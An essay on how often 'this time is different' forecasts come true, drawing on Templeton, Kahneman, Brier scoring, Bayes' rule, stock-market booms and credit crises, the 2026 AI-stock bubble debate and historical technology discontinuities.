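# The track record of "this time is different" arguments in forecasting

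## What the claim "this time is different" says, and how to score it

Most forecasting starts from what happened before. A bank, for example, estimates how many borrowers will default from how many defaulted in earlier years. People who argue that "this time is different" accept the history but expect the present case to depart from it. The phrase comes from investing, where people use it mostly as an accusation, and the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff made it the title of their history of financial crises. People make the same argument about epidemics, wars and new technologies. In any of these fields, a *novelty claim* is a statement that a case will end outside the pattern of earlier similar cases.

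A few famous failures don't show how often claims that "this time is different" come true. To measure that, we need to define what counts as a claim and what counts as a failure, and then find the claims that have been forgotten.

### Templeton's rule

Writers on this phrase usually cite the fund manager John Templeton (1912–2008). In Rule 11, on learning from mistakes, *16 Rules for Investment Success* (Templeton, 1993) describes "this time is different" as "among the four most costly words in the annals of investing", but only "when in fact it's virtually a repeat of an earlier situation".

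People who quote the rule sometimes drop the condition. Firstlinks' *Why are we convinced 'this time it's different'?*, from an Australian investment newsletter, replaces it with an ellipsis. Without the condition, the rule rejects every novelty claim. The full rule rejects only false ones, which is close to true by definition and doesn't help a forecaster who does not yet know whether the situation is a repeat.

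Writers also disagree about whether the rule dates from 1933 or 1993. *Defining 'This Time is Different'*, from the finance blog A Wealth of Common Sense, gives 1933, and so does Morningstar's *Maybe not the four most-costly words in investing*. That date cannot be right, because Templeton's article discusses the crash of 1987, counts stock returns up to June 1991 and welcomes the fall of communism. The fund company Franklin Templeton, which reprints the article, says that it first appeared in 1993 in *World Monitor*, a monthly from the Christian Science Monitor. Presumably someone mistyped 1993 as 1933 and later writers copied the error.

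The slogan is older than the article. Popik, in *The four most expensive words in the English language*, found a version in the Miami Herald of 24 February 1987, from a market watcher named Kern who added that "it's never different". By October of that year, Anise Wallace of the New York Times was crediting Templeton with the line, in an article that Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, quotes at length in *This Time It's Different* (2019). Wallace also reported that Templeton, unlike Kern, conceded that people who say things are different are right 20 percent of the time, though this is rarely mentioned when the slogan is repeated. The passage gives no list of cases behind the figure, so it is an experienced investor's guess.

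### Circumstances, mechanisms and outcomes

Two people who argue over whether this time is different may be arguing over separate statements.

Circumstances always differ. A Wealth of Common Sense's *This Time Really Is Different* (2017) gives good examples from the American stock market. In 1957 the S&P 500 index held 425 industrial companies, 60 utilities, 15 railroads and no financial companies. Individuals once did more than 90 percent of the trading on the New York Stock Exchange, but by 2017 professionals did 95 percent. These changes are real, but listing them is not a forecast, because one could have drawn up a similar list before every crash and before every year without one.

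A claim about mechanism goes further by naming a change and arguing that it will stop whatever produced the old pattern. *Will It Be Different This Time?* (Marks, 1996) repeats the reasons Wallace collected in 1987 for why share prices need not fall: the economy had learned to correct itself painlessly, the gold standard might return, world peace looked likelier, and foreigners with large dollar holdings would keep buying American stocks. Wallace wrote that many of these reasons would have "some element of truth", and that the danger lay in assuming that the new factor, such as Japanese buying, would continue without interruption. Such an argument can have a sound premise and still reach a false conclusion. One can examine whether a mechanism is strong enough and will last, but one can't score the claim until somebody says what will follow from the mechanism and when.

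The remaining claim, about outcome, is that a stated quantity will lie outside its past range by a stated date. Only this claim can be scored. People who expect the old pattern to hold must also state a quantity and a date. In 2019, when asked whether the United States was heading for a recession, Marks answered with "a simple 'yes'" and added that he could never be proved wrong. He was joking, but he was right, because a prediction that the cycle will turn eventually can't be refuted, and neither can a remark that markets have changed.

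Templeton did better at the end of the same 1993 article. He saw "at least an even chance" that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, then somewhat over 3,000, would reach 6,000 by the start of the twenty-first century. That forecast has a quantity, a threshold, a date and a lower bound on the probability. Whether it is a novelty claim depends on the precedent chosen. A *no-change forecast* assumes that the latest value will persist, which would have left the Dow near 3,000. A *trend extrapolation* assumes that the recent rate of change will persist. Reaching 6,000 in seven years required growth of nine or ten percent a year, and the index had more than tripled in the five years before October 1987. Templeton was therefore predicting a large break from the no-change forecast but nothing unusual relative to the recent trend. Many disagreements about precedent are about which of these baselines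 to use, and the parties seldom state their choice.

Forecasts of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, show how hard it can be to make an outcome checkable. The term comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky gave his forecast a date and a lower bound on its probability, putting the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He also said such a change would not be unprecedented, because the agricultural and industrial revolutions were two such changes in about 10,000 years.

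It is hard to judge whether the predicted event has happened. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone object in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition imagine something too small, since on six measures of human power and well-being, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far greater than that from the Black Death or either world war. He adds that the full effect need not have arrived by the deadline and might only be more or less locked in by then, which a judge in 2036 could find very hard to see. Some economists, such as those at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), add the condition that the transition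 take much less time than the earlier two. Karnofsky's fallback definition is easier to check, since one of its tests is whether AI can do, at about the cost of human labour, the jobs that made up most full-time employment worldwide in 2016.

### The textbook committee

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had finished an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he then asked everyone to write down privately how long the rest would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

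Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox had not considered this before. He said about 40 percent had never finished and, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. When asked how this team compared with those, he rated it slightly below average. The members discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight more years, and the schools never used it.

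Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named these two ways of forecasting the *inside view* and the *outside view*. An inside-view forecast is based on the particulars of the case, such as the number of chapters and the months needed for each. An outside-view forecast is based on the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurred in a *reference class*, the set of past cases used for comparison. (Later writers have used "outside view" much more broadly, and that usage is disputed.) Here the reference class was the teams that Fox could remember, and the base rate of failure was 40 percent.

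The estimate of two years was an extreme novelty claim, because no known team had needed fewer than seven. Nobody in the room said that this time was different, and they did not notice they were implying it because they had not looked at the record. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes this as normal for decision makers, who tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. If that is right, only a small share of novelty claims are openly stated and argued for.

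Fox gave his figures from memory, and Kahneman calls their close match with the actual eight years "surely a fluke" that should not count as evidence for the method. He recommends starting with the base rate and then adjusting it. If all we know about a woman is that she lives in New York, our best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If we then learn that her son plays centre for his school basketball team, we should guess higher.

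### Scoring a probability, and changing one

Forecasters commonly grade such guesses with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If we read Templeton's "at least an even chance" as 0.5, his forecast scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, because the Dow passed 6,000 in October 1996. It would also have scored 0.25 if the Dow had never reached 6,000, since a forecast of 0.5 scores the same either way. A forecast of 90 percent would have scored 0.01 because the Dow reached 6,000, and 0.81 if it had not.

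A single score says little about skill, so one averages over many forecasts. This is also how forecasting tournaments can identify *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accuracy in them. Suppose that Templeton's 20 percent is correct and consider three people who each judge a long run of novelty claims:

- One always says that it is never different, a probability of 0. The average score is 0.20.
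- One always believes the claim, a probability of 1. The average score is 0.80.
- One always states the base rate, 0.2. The average score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

The cynic is right four times out of five but still scores worse than someone who knows only the base rate. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) designed the score so that a weather forecaster with no skill would do better to state the usual frequency of rain than to name the most common weather every day. His original version added the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the range now usual. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Saying 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19, and the difference shows how much the forecaster's knowledge of particular days improved the score.

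How far should particulars move a forecast away from the base rate? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of a medical test in a population with one sick patient for every four healthy ones. The test comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the initial 1:4 odds of being sick by 3 gives odds of 3:4, which is a probability of 3/(3+4), or about 43 percent.

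The same calculation works for a novelty claim as for the illness. If a feature appears before 90 percent of real breaks and only 30 percent of repeats, finding it should raise the forecast of a break from 20 percent to 43 percent. A persuasive story is usually much weaker evidence, because persuasive stories also circulate before repeats. If good arguments for a break circulate before 95 percent of breaks and 90 percent of repeats, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and hearing such an argument raises the forecast from 20 percent to 21 percent.

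Several arguments together help more than one only if they are separate. According to *Inductive Logic* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likelihoods multiply when the pieces of evidence are probabilistically independent given the hypothesis. Two independent findings with a ratio of 3 each would move odds of 1:4 to 9:4, or 69 percent. If the second only restates the first, the forecast stays at 43 percent. The four reasons that Wallace listed in 1987 count for less than four independent findings, even though they look varied, because a market that has risen for five years makes people go looking for reasons.

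### Two ways to be wrong

A yes-or-no forecast has four possible results. The standard example is a set of tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made for 18 districts between March and May 1884. His counts are in brackets below, where the "break" is a tornado.

| | Break occurred | Pattern held |
|---|---|---|
| Break predicted | Correct novelty claim (28) | False novelty (72) |
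| No break predicted | False precedent (23) | Correct precedent claim (2,680) |

*False novelty* means predicting a break that does not come, and *false precedent* means predicting that a pattern will hold when it actually breaks. Templeton's slogan is a warning against false novelty only, and there is no equally famous slogan about false precedent.

Finley reported that more than 95 percent of his forecasts were correct, and the figure for the whole table is 96.6 percent. According to *The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996), G. K. Gilbert pointed out within two months that a person who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2 percent of the time. But that person would have missed all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley predicted. The logician C. S. Peirce soon proposed scoring a forecaster by the share of tornadoes he predicted minus the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false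 alarm. On this measure Finley scores 0.52, and anyone who always gives the same forecast scores zero.

The table also shows that a forecaster can have real skill even when most of his warnings are wrong. Finley predicted a tornado before 55 percent of tornadoes and before 2.6 percent of quiet periods, a likelihood ratio of about 21. Evidence about markets or wars is rarely that strong. But the prior odds of a tornado were about 1 to 54, so even after his warning a tornado was less likely than not, and 72 of his 100 warnings were false alarms. When breaks are rare, most novelty claims will be false even if the people making them know something, so a low success rate is not enough reason to ignore them.

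How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm a miss does, and in some fields that harm varies enormously from case to case. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* when its rare extreme values account for much of the total, so that past averages mislead. Stock prices are closer to this than human height, where no single person can shift a city's average. Morningstar's *What Black Monday taught us* recounts that the Dow fell 23 percent on 19 October 1987, from 2,246 to 1,738, without unusually bad economic news. Nobody could have predicted a fall of that size from the average of earlier trading days.

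Heavy tails also complicate the definition of a novelty claim. Given enough time, a heavy-tailed quantity will usually set a new record even if the mechanism behind it stays the same. So someone can correctly predict a record outcome while being wrong that anything has changed.

### Why remembered cases misstate the record

The table is much harder to fill in for novelty claims than for tornadoes, because nobody keeps systematic records of the claims. People rely on the cases they remember, and they remember some kinds of cases more readily than others.

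Wallace's article is itself an example. Marks admires it and emphasizes that it appeared eight days before Black Monday. If prices had drifted upward for another three years, people might not have been quoting it in 2019. Warnings that came too early and novelty claims that did no harm drop out of the collection, leaving the disasters. Selection can just as easily make a forecaster look good. In *Taking the Temperature*, Marks (2023) says he sent a reporter five memos with market calls from 2000 to 2020, and acknowledges that he chose them partly because the calls "turned out to be right". Fortune (2023) then wrote of "five prophetic predictions". Five calls chosen partly for their success cannot establish that Marks is an excellent judge of markets, though he may well be one.

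Correct novelty claims are easy to overlook because they stop looking like claims once they come true. Templeton mentions in passing that a Dow of over 3,000 had "seemed extreme to some" ten years earlier, when he calculated that it was a realistic possibility. By 1993 that level was ordinary. Hindsight also makes failed claims look more obviously wrong than they did at the time. In October 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *The World Economy is still Flying High After the Crash* asked whether Tokyo share prices were insane or whether there was "something different about that market". The answer seems obvious today, but prices kept rising for more than a year, and a sceptic who predicted a fall within twelve months would have been wrong.

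Nobody knows how many claims people made, either. Meteorologists have a milder form of this problem. Glahn (2005) notes that the table for modern tornado warnings is incomplete because nobody knows the number for the fourth cell, occasions with neither a warning nor a tornado. Without Finley's 2,680 such occasions, one could still calculate that 28 percent of his warnings came true and that he caught 55 percent of tornadoes, but not the likelihood ratio of 21. For novelty claims, all four cells are doubtful. Few people publish a prediction that next year will be ordinary, and failed predictions by obscure people are forgotten. Templeton's 20 percent has this weakness, as does any percentage estimated from recalled cases. The remedy is to fix the list of claims before looking at the outcomes, for instance by taking every forecast in a tournament.

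Even a complete list can contain fewer independent cases than it appears to. In 2019 Marks set out nine propositions that would need things to be different this time, among them economic strength without inflation, interest rates that stay "lower for longer", and deficits that can grow without trouble. These propositions are related, since cheap borrowing depends on low inflation. When American inflation passed 9 percent in 2022 and the Federal Reserve pushed its rate above 5 percent the following year, the claims about inflation and interest rates failed together from one cause. As a rough statistical correction, if each pair among *n* cases has correlation ρ, the cases carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine claims with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry about as much information as 1.8 independent claims.

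## Financial crises and stock market booms

Finance has longer records than any other field in which people argue that this time is different. Researchers who study past crises find that people made the argument before one disaster after another. This seems to contradict research on booms, which shows that most booms did not end in disaster.

### Eight centuries of crises

The best-known collection is *This Time is Different* (Rogoff and Reinhart, 2009), which covers government defaults, banking panics, currency crashes and bursts of inflation in 66 countries on five continents over eight centuries. (The disputed spreadsheet for which many people remember the two economists belongs to another work, their 2010 paper on government debt and growth.)

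Reinhart and Rogoff (2009) use "this time is different syndrome" for the belief that crises happen to other people, in other countries and at other times, and that the old rules of valuation no longer apply to us. Reinhart said at the Carnegie Council that they meant the title of their book, *This Time Is Different*, ironically. People who hold this belief usually have reasons for it, and Rogoff listed some for PBS: finance is now global, we run our economy better than others did, and foreigners lend to us "because they love us". In the 1920s, according to getAbstract's summary of the book, conventional wisdom held that large wars were over.

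The most famous justification came from Irving Fisher, a leading economist at Yale. In mid-October 1929 he said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau", citing rising earnings and the benefits of research and better management to industry. He also made predictions specific enough to check. He doubted that the market would soon fall by 50 or 60 points, and he expected it to be a good deal higher within a few months. The Dow then stood at around 340. Two weeks later it closed at 230, and in July 1932 it reached 41.

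Fisher was answering Roger Babson, a business forecaster who had predicted such a fall. Babson was right, but by his own account he had made the same prediction in 1927 and 1928. Even after the October 1929 crash, the Dow was still higher than in September 1927, so anyone who sold on his first warning had to wait well over two years to profit from it.

Reinhart and Rogoff's 2008 paper "This Time Is Different" argues that people keep making the claim, despite its bad record, because defaults are so widely spaced. Nearly every country defaults repeatedly on its way to becoming an advanced economy, but the defaults come years or decades apart, which creates an illusion that things have changed. As a rough illustration, if a country has a 2 percent chance of default each year, an official with a 20-year career has a 67 percent chance (0.98^20) of never seeing one. A career without a default would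 therefore tell the official very little about the country's risk.

This evidence shows that people often believed "this time is different" before crises. A forecaster needs to know how often a crisis follows that belief, which requires also counting the booms that ended well, and a history of crises leaves those out.

### Counting all the booms

William Goetzmann, a finance professor at Yale, studied booms in whole national stock markets. For *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015), he combined yearly returns for 21 countries from 1900 to 2014 with older indexes for about 20 more, mostly emerging markets. He included markets that wars and revolutions had destroyed, entering them as total or near-total losses. Leaving them out would have made booms look safer than they were.

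Markets doubled over three years on 460 occasions, about 14 percent of the three-year periods in the data. Five years after such a doubling, 10.4 percent of the markets had lost at least half their value, erasing the gain. The figure for all periods was 6.3 percent. A market that had doubled was about twice as likely to double again as to halve.

Faster booms were riskier, but crashes were still uncommon after them. On 72 occasions a market doubled in a single year. In the following year, three of these markets (Argentina, Austria and Poland) lost half their value, while six doubled again. After five years, about 15 percent had halved.

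Full reversals were rare among all the booms that Goetzmann counted, and investors usually kept their gains. The person claiming an exception was therefore the one who predicted a full reversal, though someone who has read only about crises would think it was the investor who expected the gains to last. Goetzmann illustrates the cost of false alarms with Genoa, where shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a financial institution, doubled in 1602. An investor who sold the next year would have missed a 20-year boom and waited 80 years to be proved right.

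Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the exercise for the United States alone, using monthly prices. They found 394 episodes in which the market had risen by at least 50 percent in three years. Within the next five years, the market rose by at least another 50 percent after 144 of the episodes and fully reversed its gain after 50. In at least 200 cases, it did neither.

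The figure of 394 overstates the number of separate episodes, because the researchers look back over three years from every month in the series. Windows ending in June and July 1928 share 35 of their 36 months, so if the first shows a boom, the second probably does too, and the 1929 crash follows both. The count therefore includes that crash repeatedly. The 232 years contain only 77 separate three-year periods, most of which had no boom.

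Overlap between episodes most weakens the evidence on extreme booms, which are the ones people care about. The market doubled within three years in only 65 episodes. In seven of these it doubled again and in ten it fully reversed, and Goetzmann and colleagues warn that these cases may come from one or two historical events. They say that any precise odds based on such counts "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence". They also write that further booms outnumber reversals at every size of boom, but their own figures for doublings contradict this. For rises of 75 percent, the two outcomes are about equal, at 30 and 29. The reassuring ratio of 144 to 50 therefore applies to moderate booms, and nobody has enough data to say whether it applies to very large ones.

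The higher number of gains than losses after booms does not show that a boom itself is a good sign, because stock markets tend to rise over time and one would expect the same after almost any starting point. The US record may also be a poor guide to other markets, since the United States grew from a small emerging market into the world's largest over this period. An investor in Saint Petersburg before 1917, for example, would have drawn similar lessons from the past and lost everything.

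### Industries that doubled

Investors often say "this time is different" about a single industry, and here the record looks much worse. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested the economist Eugene Fama's doubt that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. In American data from 1928 to 2012, they found 40 cases in which an industry returned at least 100 percent in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases, the industry then fell by at least 40 percent from some point in the following two years. Over all two-year periods, the chance of such a fall was 14 percent.

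By Bayes' rule, the increase from 14 percent to 53 percent gives the run-up a likelihood ratio of almost 7, which makes it far stronger evidence than the persuasive story in the previous section. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.7 for Goetzmann's doublings of national markets. Crashes were even more common after larger run-ups. Of the 15 industries that gained 150 percent, 12 went on to crash.

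But Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after a run-up, the 40 industries returned 0 percent on average, in line with the market, because the 21 that crashed lost an average of 42 percent and the other 19 gained an average of 46 percent. Someone who sold every industry after it doubled would have avoided most of the crashes but earned no more on average than by holding the market.

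Goetzmann and colleagues argue that crashes can become much more likely after a boom without lowering the average return, because an industry that has just doubled is usually one whose price moves a lot in both directions. If two-year returns follow a bell curve (on a logarithmic scale) centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, a fall of 40 percent or more has a probability of about 2 percent. Doubling the standard deviation raises that probability to about 15 percent. The probability of a rise of 67 percent or more, the same distance in the other direction, increases by the same amount, and the centre of the curve stays at zero. On this argument, a forecaster who sees a boom should widen the range of outcomes without moving its centre.

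This explains only part of the difference. Greenwood and colleagues compared industries with the same past volatility and found that those with a run-up still crashed far more often. They did not find a matching increase in large gains. Of the industries whose stocks had doubled, only 18 percent went on to beat the return on safe government bills by 40 percentage points over two years, compared with 20 percent of those that had risen by half. Goetzmann and colleagues, who defined a boom as a doubling in 12 months, found that large gains and large losses both became more common. With 40 or 50 booms in each sample, I would expect such disagreements, and neither result is firm.

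Differing definitions of a crash also explain some of the gap. Computer hardware stocks first met the run-up test in March 1999. They rose another 113 percent over the next 17 months, then fell 68 percent, to 32 percent below their March 1999 price. Greenwood and colleagues count this as a crash because they measure from the peak. Goetzmann's 2015 rule compares the price at the end of the boom with the price at a fixed later date, and by that measure hardware had not halved after two years. Measuring from the peak suits someone who might buy at the top, while Goetzmann's rule suits someone who already owns the shares.

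These 40 run-ups are also not fully independent, because the 21 crashes fall into about eight short periods. Four of the crashes date from 1928 and 1929, when car, chemical, electrical equipment and utility stocks all soared and fell together. Greenwood and colleagues account for this clustering in their statistics. They found a similar pattern abroad, where 53 of 107 run-ups ended in a crash, but the normal crash rate there was already 24 percent, and many countries shared the same booms.

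They also looked for features that separate the run-ups that crashed from those that did not. Crashes were more likely when volatility had increased, companies were issuing many new shares, the price rise had accelerated and the newest firms' shares had risen most. Heavy trading, which many accounts of bubbles emphasize, was about as common in the run-ups that did not crash, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Sales growth did not help to identify which American run-ups would crash, though it helped somewhat in the international data. On this evidence, the argument that companies in a boom have real revenue should change a forecast very little.

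### Booms that run on credit

A stock market can fall by half without causing a banking crisis. The best available evidence suggests that whether a crisis follows depends on borrowing. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They marked a country as overheated if, over three years, its business credit growth was in the top fifth of the sample and its share price growth was in the top third. They applied a similar test to household credit and house prices.

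The chance of a financial crisis within three years was about 40 percent after either kind of overheating, compared with about 7 percent in normal times, when neither credit nor asset prices had surged. Fast credit growth predicted crises only weakly unless asset prices had also surged. The result holds when the data stop before 2008, and when the thresholds use only information available at the time. These checks make it less likely that the pattern was fitted to past crises in hindsight.

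| Study | Boom | Bad ending | After a boom | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goetzmann | National market doubles in three years | Value at least halves after five years | 10.4% | 6.3% in all periods |
| Goetzmann and colleagues | US market rises 50% in three years | Full reversal within five years | 50 of 394 overlapping episodes | None given |
| Greenwood and colleagues | US industry doubles in two years and far outpaces the market | Fall of 40% from any point within two years | 53% | 14% in all periods |
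| *Predictable Financial Crises* | Credit and asset prices surge over three years | Financial crisis within three years | About 40% | About 7% in normal times |

The United States met the household test from 2002 to 2006. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, who also took account of overheating in other countries, put the chance of an American crisis within three years at 31 percent in 2002 and 51 percent in 2006. Hank Paulson, Tim Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who managed the crisis when it came, all described such events as unpredictable. They were right that nobody could have known a crisis was coming, even at 51 percent, but that chance was far higher than the 7 percent of normal times.

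Accounts of the 2008 financial crisis usually focus on bankers who thought that new securities had made risk harmless, but relying on the wrong precedent was also a mistake. In July 2005 an interviewer asked Bernanke, then the chief economic adviser to President Bush, what would happen if house prices fell across the country. He thought this was unlikely because the country had never had a nationwide decline. That was roughly true of the decades since the Depression, but a forecaster who used only that base rate would have missed the crisis. A forecast based on the longer international record of credit booms would have been much better.

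The overheating test gives false alarms and also misses crises. Most overheated countries had no crisis within three years, and 36 percent of crises came without overheating in the previous three years. Stricter thresholds produce fewer false alarms but miss more crises. The researchers conclude that a government should do nothing about an overheated credit market only if it thinks false alarms are extremely costly compared with missed crises.

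### Right about the internet, wrong about the price

People who said in 1999 that the internet made this time different were claiming both that it would change how people shop, work and communicate, and that shares in internet and computer companies were worth their price. They were right about the internet's effects but wrong about the shares. The Nasdaq Composite index, which included many of these companies, peaked just above 5,000 in March 2000, lost 78 percent by October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015.

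A company can succeed while its investors lose money, because the share price already includes a forecast. For example, a share might cost 100 times the company's annual profit per share. If profit triples and buyers later pay 25 times profit, which is still generous, the share loses a quarter of its value. To make money, an investor has to be right about the technology and also expect more of it than other buyers do.

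Goetzmann's review of research on bubbles long before the internet notes that investors often recognized an important innovation in advance but were too optimistic about its price. In 1720 they bet on Atlantic trade and marine insurance. In the 1920s, shares of companies with valuable patents rose more than other shares. A sceptic who predicted each crash because they thought the innovation was worthless would have been right about the price but wrong about the innovation.

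A price surge in a new technology doesn't always end in a crash either. Computer software appears three times among the 40 industry run-ups. After the run-up in August 1978 it gained another 128 percent in two years, and after the one in October 1992 another 42 percent. Only the third, in March 1999, led to a crash. The believers had a similar story each time, and a good one, so nobody could have used it to predict which of the three would fail.

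### Scoring the people who warn

Both novelty claims and warnings that the pattern will repeat should be scored. In December 1996 the economist Robert Shiller warned that American share prices were high. As Fama has pointed out, prices then doubled before they fell. Shiller's concern had a real basis, but an investor who sold on his warning could not have bought back at a lower price even at the bottom of the crash in October 2002, when the S&P 500 was still slightly above its December 1996 level.

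Grotteria and Othen's *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (2026) describes a study of 170 years of financial journalism. According to Wilkins's *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (2026), a language model went through some 796,000 articles from The Economist, picked out about 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance, and scored each one for signs of speculation. The researchers used three statistical models to combine the scores into an index. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) reports that they compared the index with 22 known bubbles, including the railway mania of the 1840s, in ten countries.

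Journalists warned of crashes far too often. On average, their articles implied a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7 percent of the time. Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) and CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) both give these figures, though they may well share a source.

The Brier score shows how costly this habit is. Someone who says 20 percent every time, when the event happens 5.7 percent of the time, gets an average score of 0.074. Someone who never warns at all gets 0.057, and someone who always states the true frequency gets 0.054. A constant warning is therefore worse than silence. (The comparison leaves out the cost of a missed crash, which may be far greater than that of a false alarm.)

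But the warnings vary, and the changes seem to carry information. Grotteria, a co-author of the study, said in a statement that the press "cries wolf all the time" and that one should ask whether it is warning louder than usual. Sputnik reports that a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40 to 50 percent, but this must rest on a small number of events, and historians chose the 22 bubbles knowing how they had ended. CFi.CN reports a more modest result, that the index reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11 percent.

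By contrast, Stolborg and Greenwood (2025), in a working paper summarized by Evidence Investor, examined thousands of booms and busts in individual American shares between 1980 and 2023. They found that before the crashes, analysts were confident, short sellers (who profit when a price falls) were inactive and the press was quiet. Perhaps journalists notice when a whole market looks expensive but miss trouble at single companies. Until someone tests that explanation, neither many warnings nor a lack of them is a good reason to feel safe.

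### The AI boom in December 2026

For September 2026, one of the three models in the study of The Economist's articles put the probability of a bubble in AI shares at 97 percent, while the other two put it at about 40 percent. London Business School's summary and most headlines mention only the 97 percent. All three models use the same scores, so their results differ because of their statistical methods. The articles also stop in 2013, and the researchers had to extend the index to 2026. Reports even differ on the same model's estimate for the dot-com boom, which is 92 percent in Sputnik's and 94 percent in Wilkins's.

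A 97 percent probability of a bubble means that the warnings look like those from periods historians now call bubbles, not that there is a 97 percent chance of a crash by a certain date. The two other models give estimates of around 40 percent, which is still high by historical standards, and a forecaster has no obvious reason to prefer the highest of the three.

Investors disagree about what comes next, though few doubt the technology. Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, argued in Foreign Affairs in October that AI has real value but fragile financing. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) carries his account in Chinese. He says technology companies invest in AI firms that then buy their services, and that leases and other hidden debts could add about $3 trillion over ten years. He expects rising interest rates in the bond market to end the boom. The article also reports that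 Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater, thinks the bubble is close to bursting, while the investor Michael Novogratz thinks the mania has not yet peaked.

Prices had already begun to fall by the autumn. CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported in September that some Wall Street analysts thought the run was ending. In late November, according to CFi.CN, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia were about 48 percent below their peak, though one company's fall does not amount to a crash of the whole industry. CFi.CN also reported that the finance scholar Owen Lamont, who had not previously seen a bubble, had by then raised his probability of one in American shares to 70 percent.

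The base rate depends on which of the earlier comparisons fits AI shares. If they belong with industries whose shares doubled in two years and far outpaced the market, about half of those crashed. Full reversals were much rarer for the American market as a whole. The 40 percent figure for financial crises applies only when credit surges across a whole economy, either to businesses along with share prices or to households along with house prices. Heavy borrowing by a few large technology companies does not necessarily meet either test. Sharma's argument about debt matters more here than the fast growth of AI companies' revenue, because sales growth did not distinguish the American run-ups that crashed from those that didn't.

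It is too early to judge the AI boom. Under the rule that Greenwood and colleagues used, a claim made in September 2026 that AI stocks are in a bubble would be correct if prices across the industry fell 40 percent by September 2028. Such a fall would refute the forecast that prices would hold, but not the forecast that AI would change the economy, just as the crash of 2000 did not refute the belief that the internet would.

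## New technologies: adoption, costs and jobs

The internet changed daily life even though internet companies' shares crashed, so share prices are a poor guide to whether claims about a technology come true. Measurements of the technology itself are a better guide. Forecasters can extend a past trend in speed, size or cost and count how often later measurements departed from it, which gives a base rate for trend breaks.

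### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, went looking for the biggest breaks. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers measure a jump by how long the old trend would have needed to produce it:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly progress − years since the last value

Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

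AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends. They contain 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 39 of these exceed a century. Many of the 39 mean little. The Eiffel Tower, for example, counts as a jump of about 10,000 years because builders had added less than a fifth to the height of the tallest pyramid in more than four thousand years, and almost any advance on such a flat trend looks enormous. AI Impacts therefore also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to be a real departure from it, and only 14 of the 39 passed.

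*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused those 14 jumps. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. In 1858, when the fastest ships took over a week to cross the Atlantic, the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. The cable broke after a month, and a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The other events include the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

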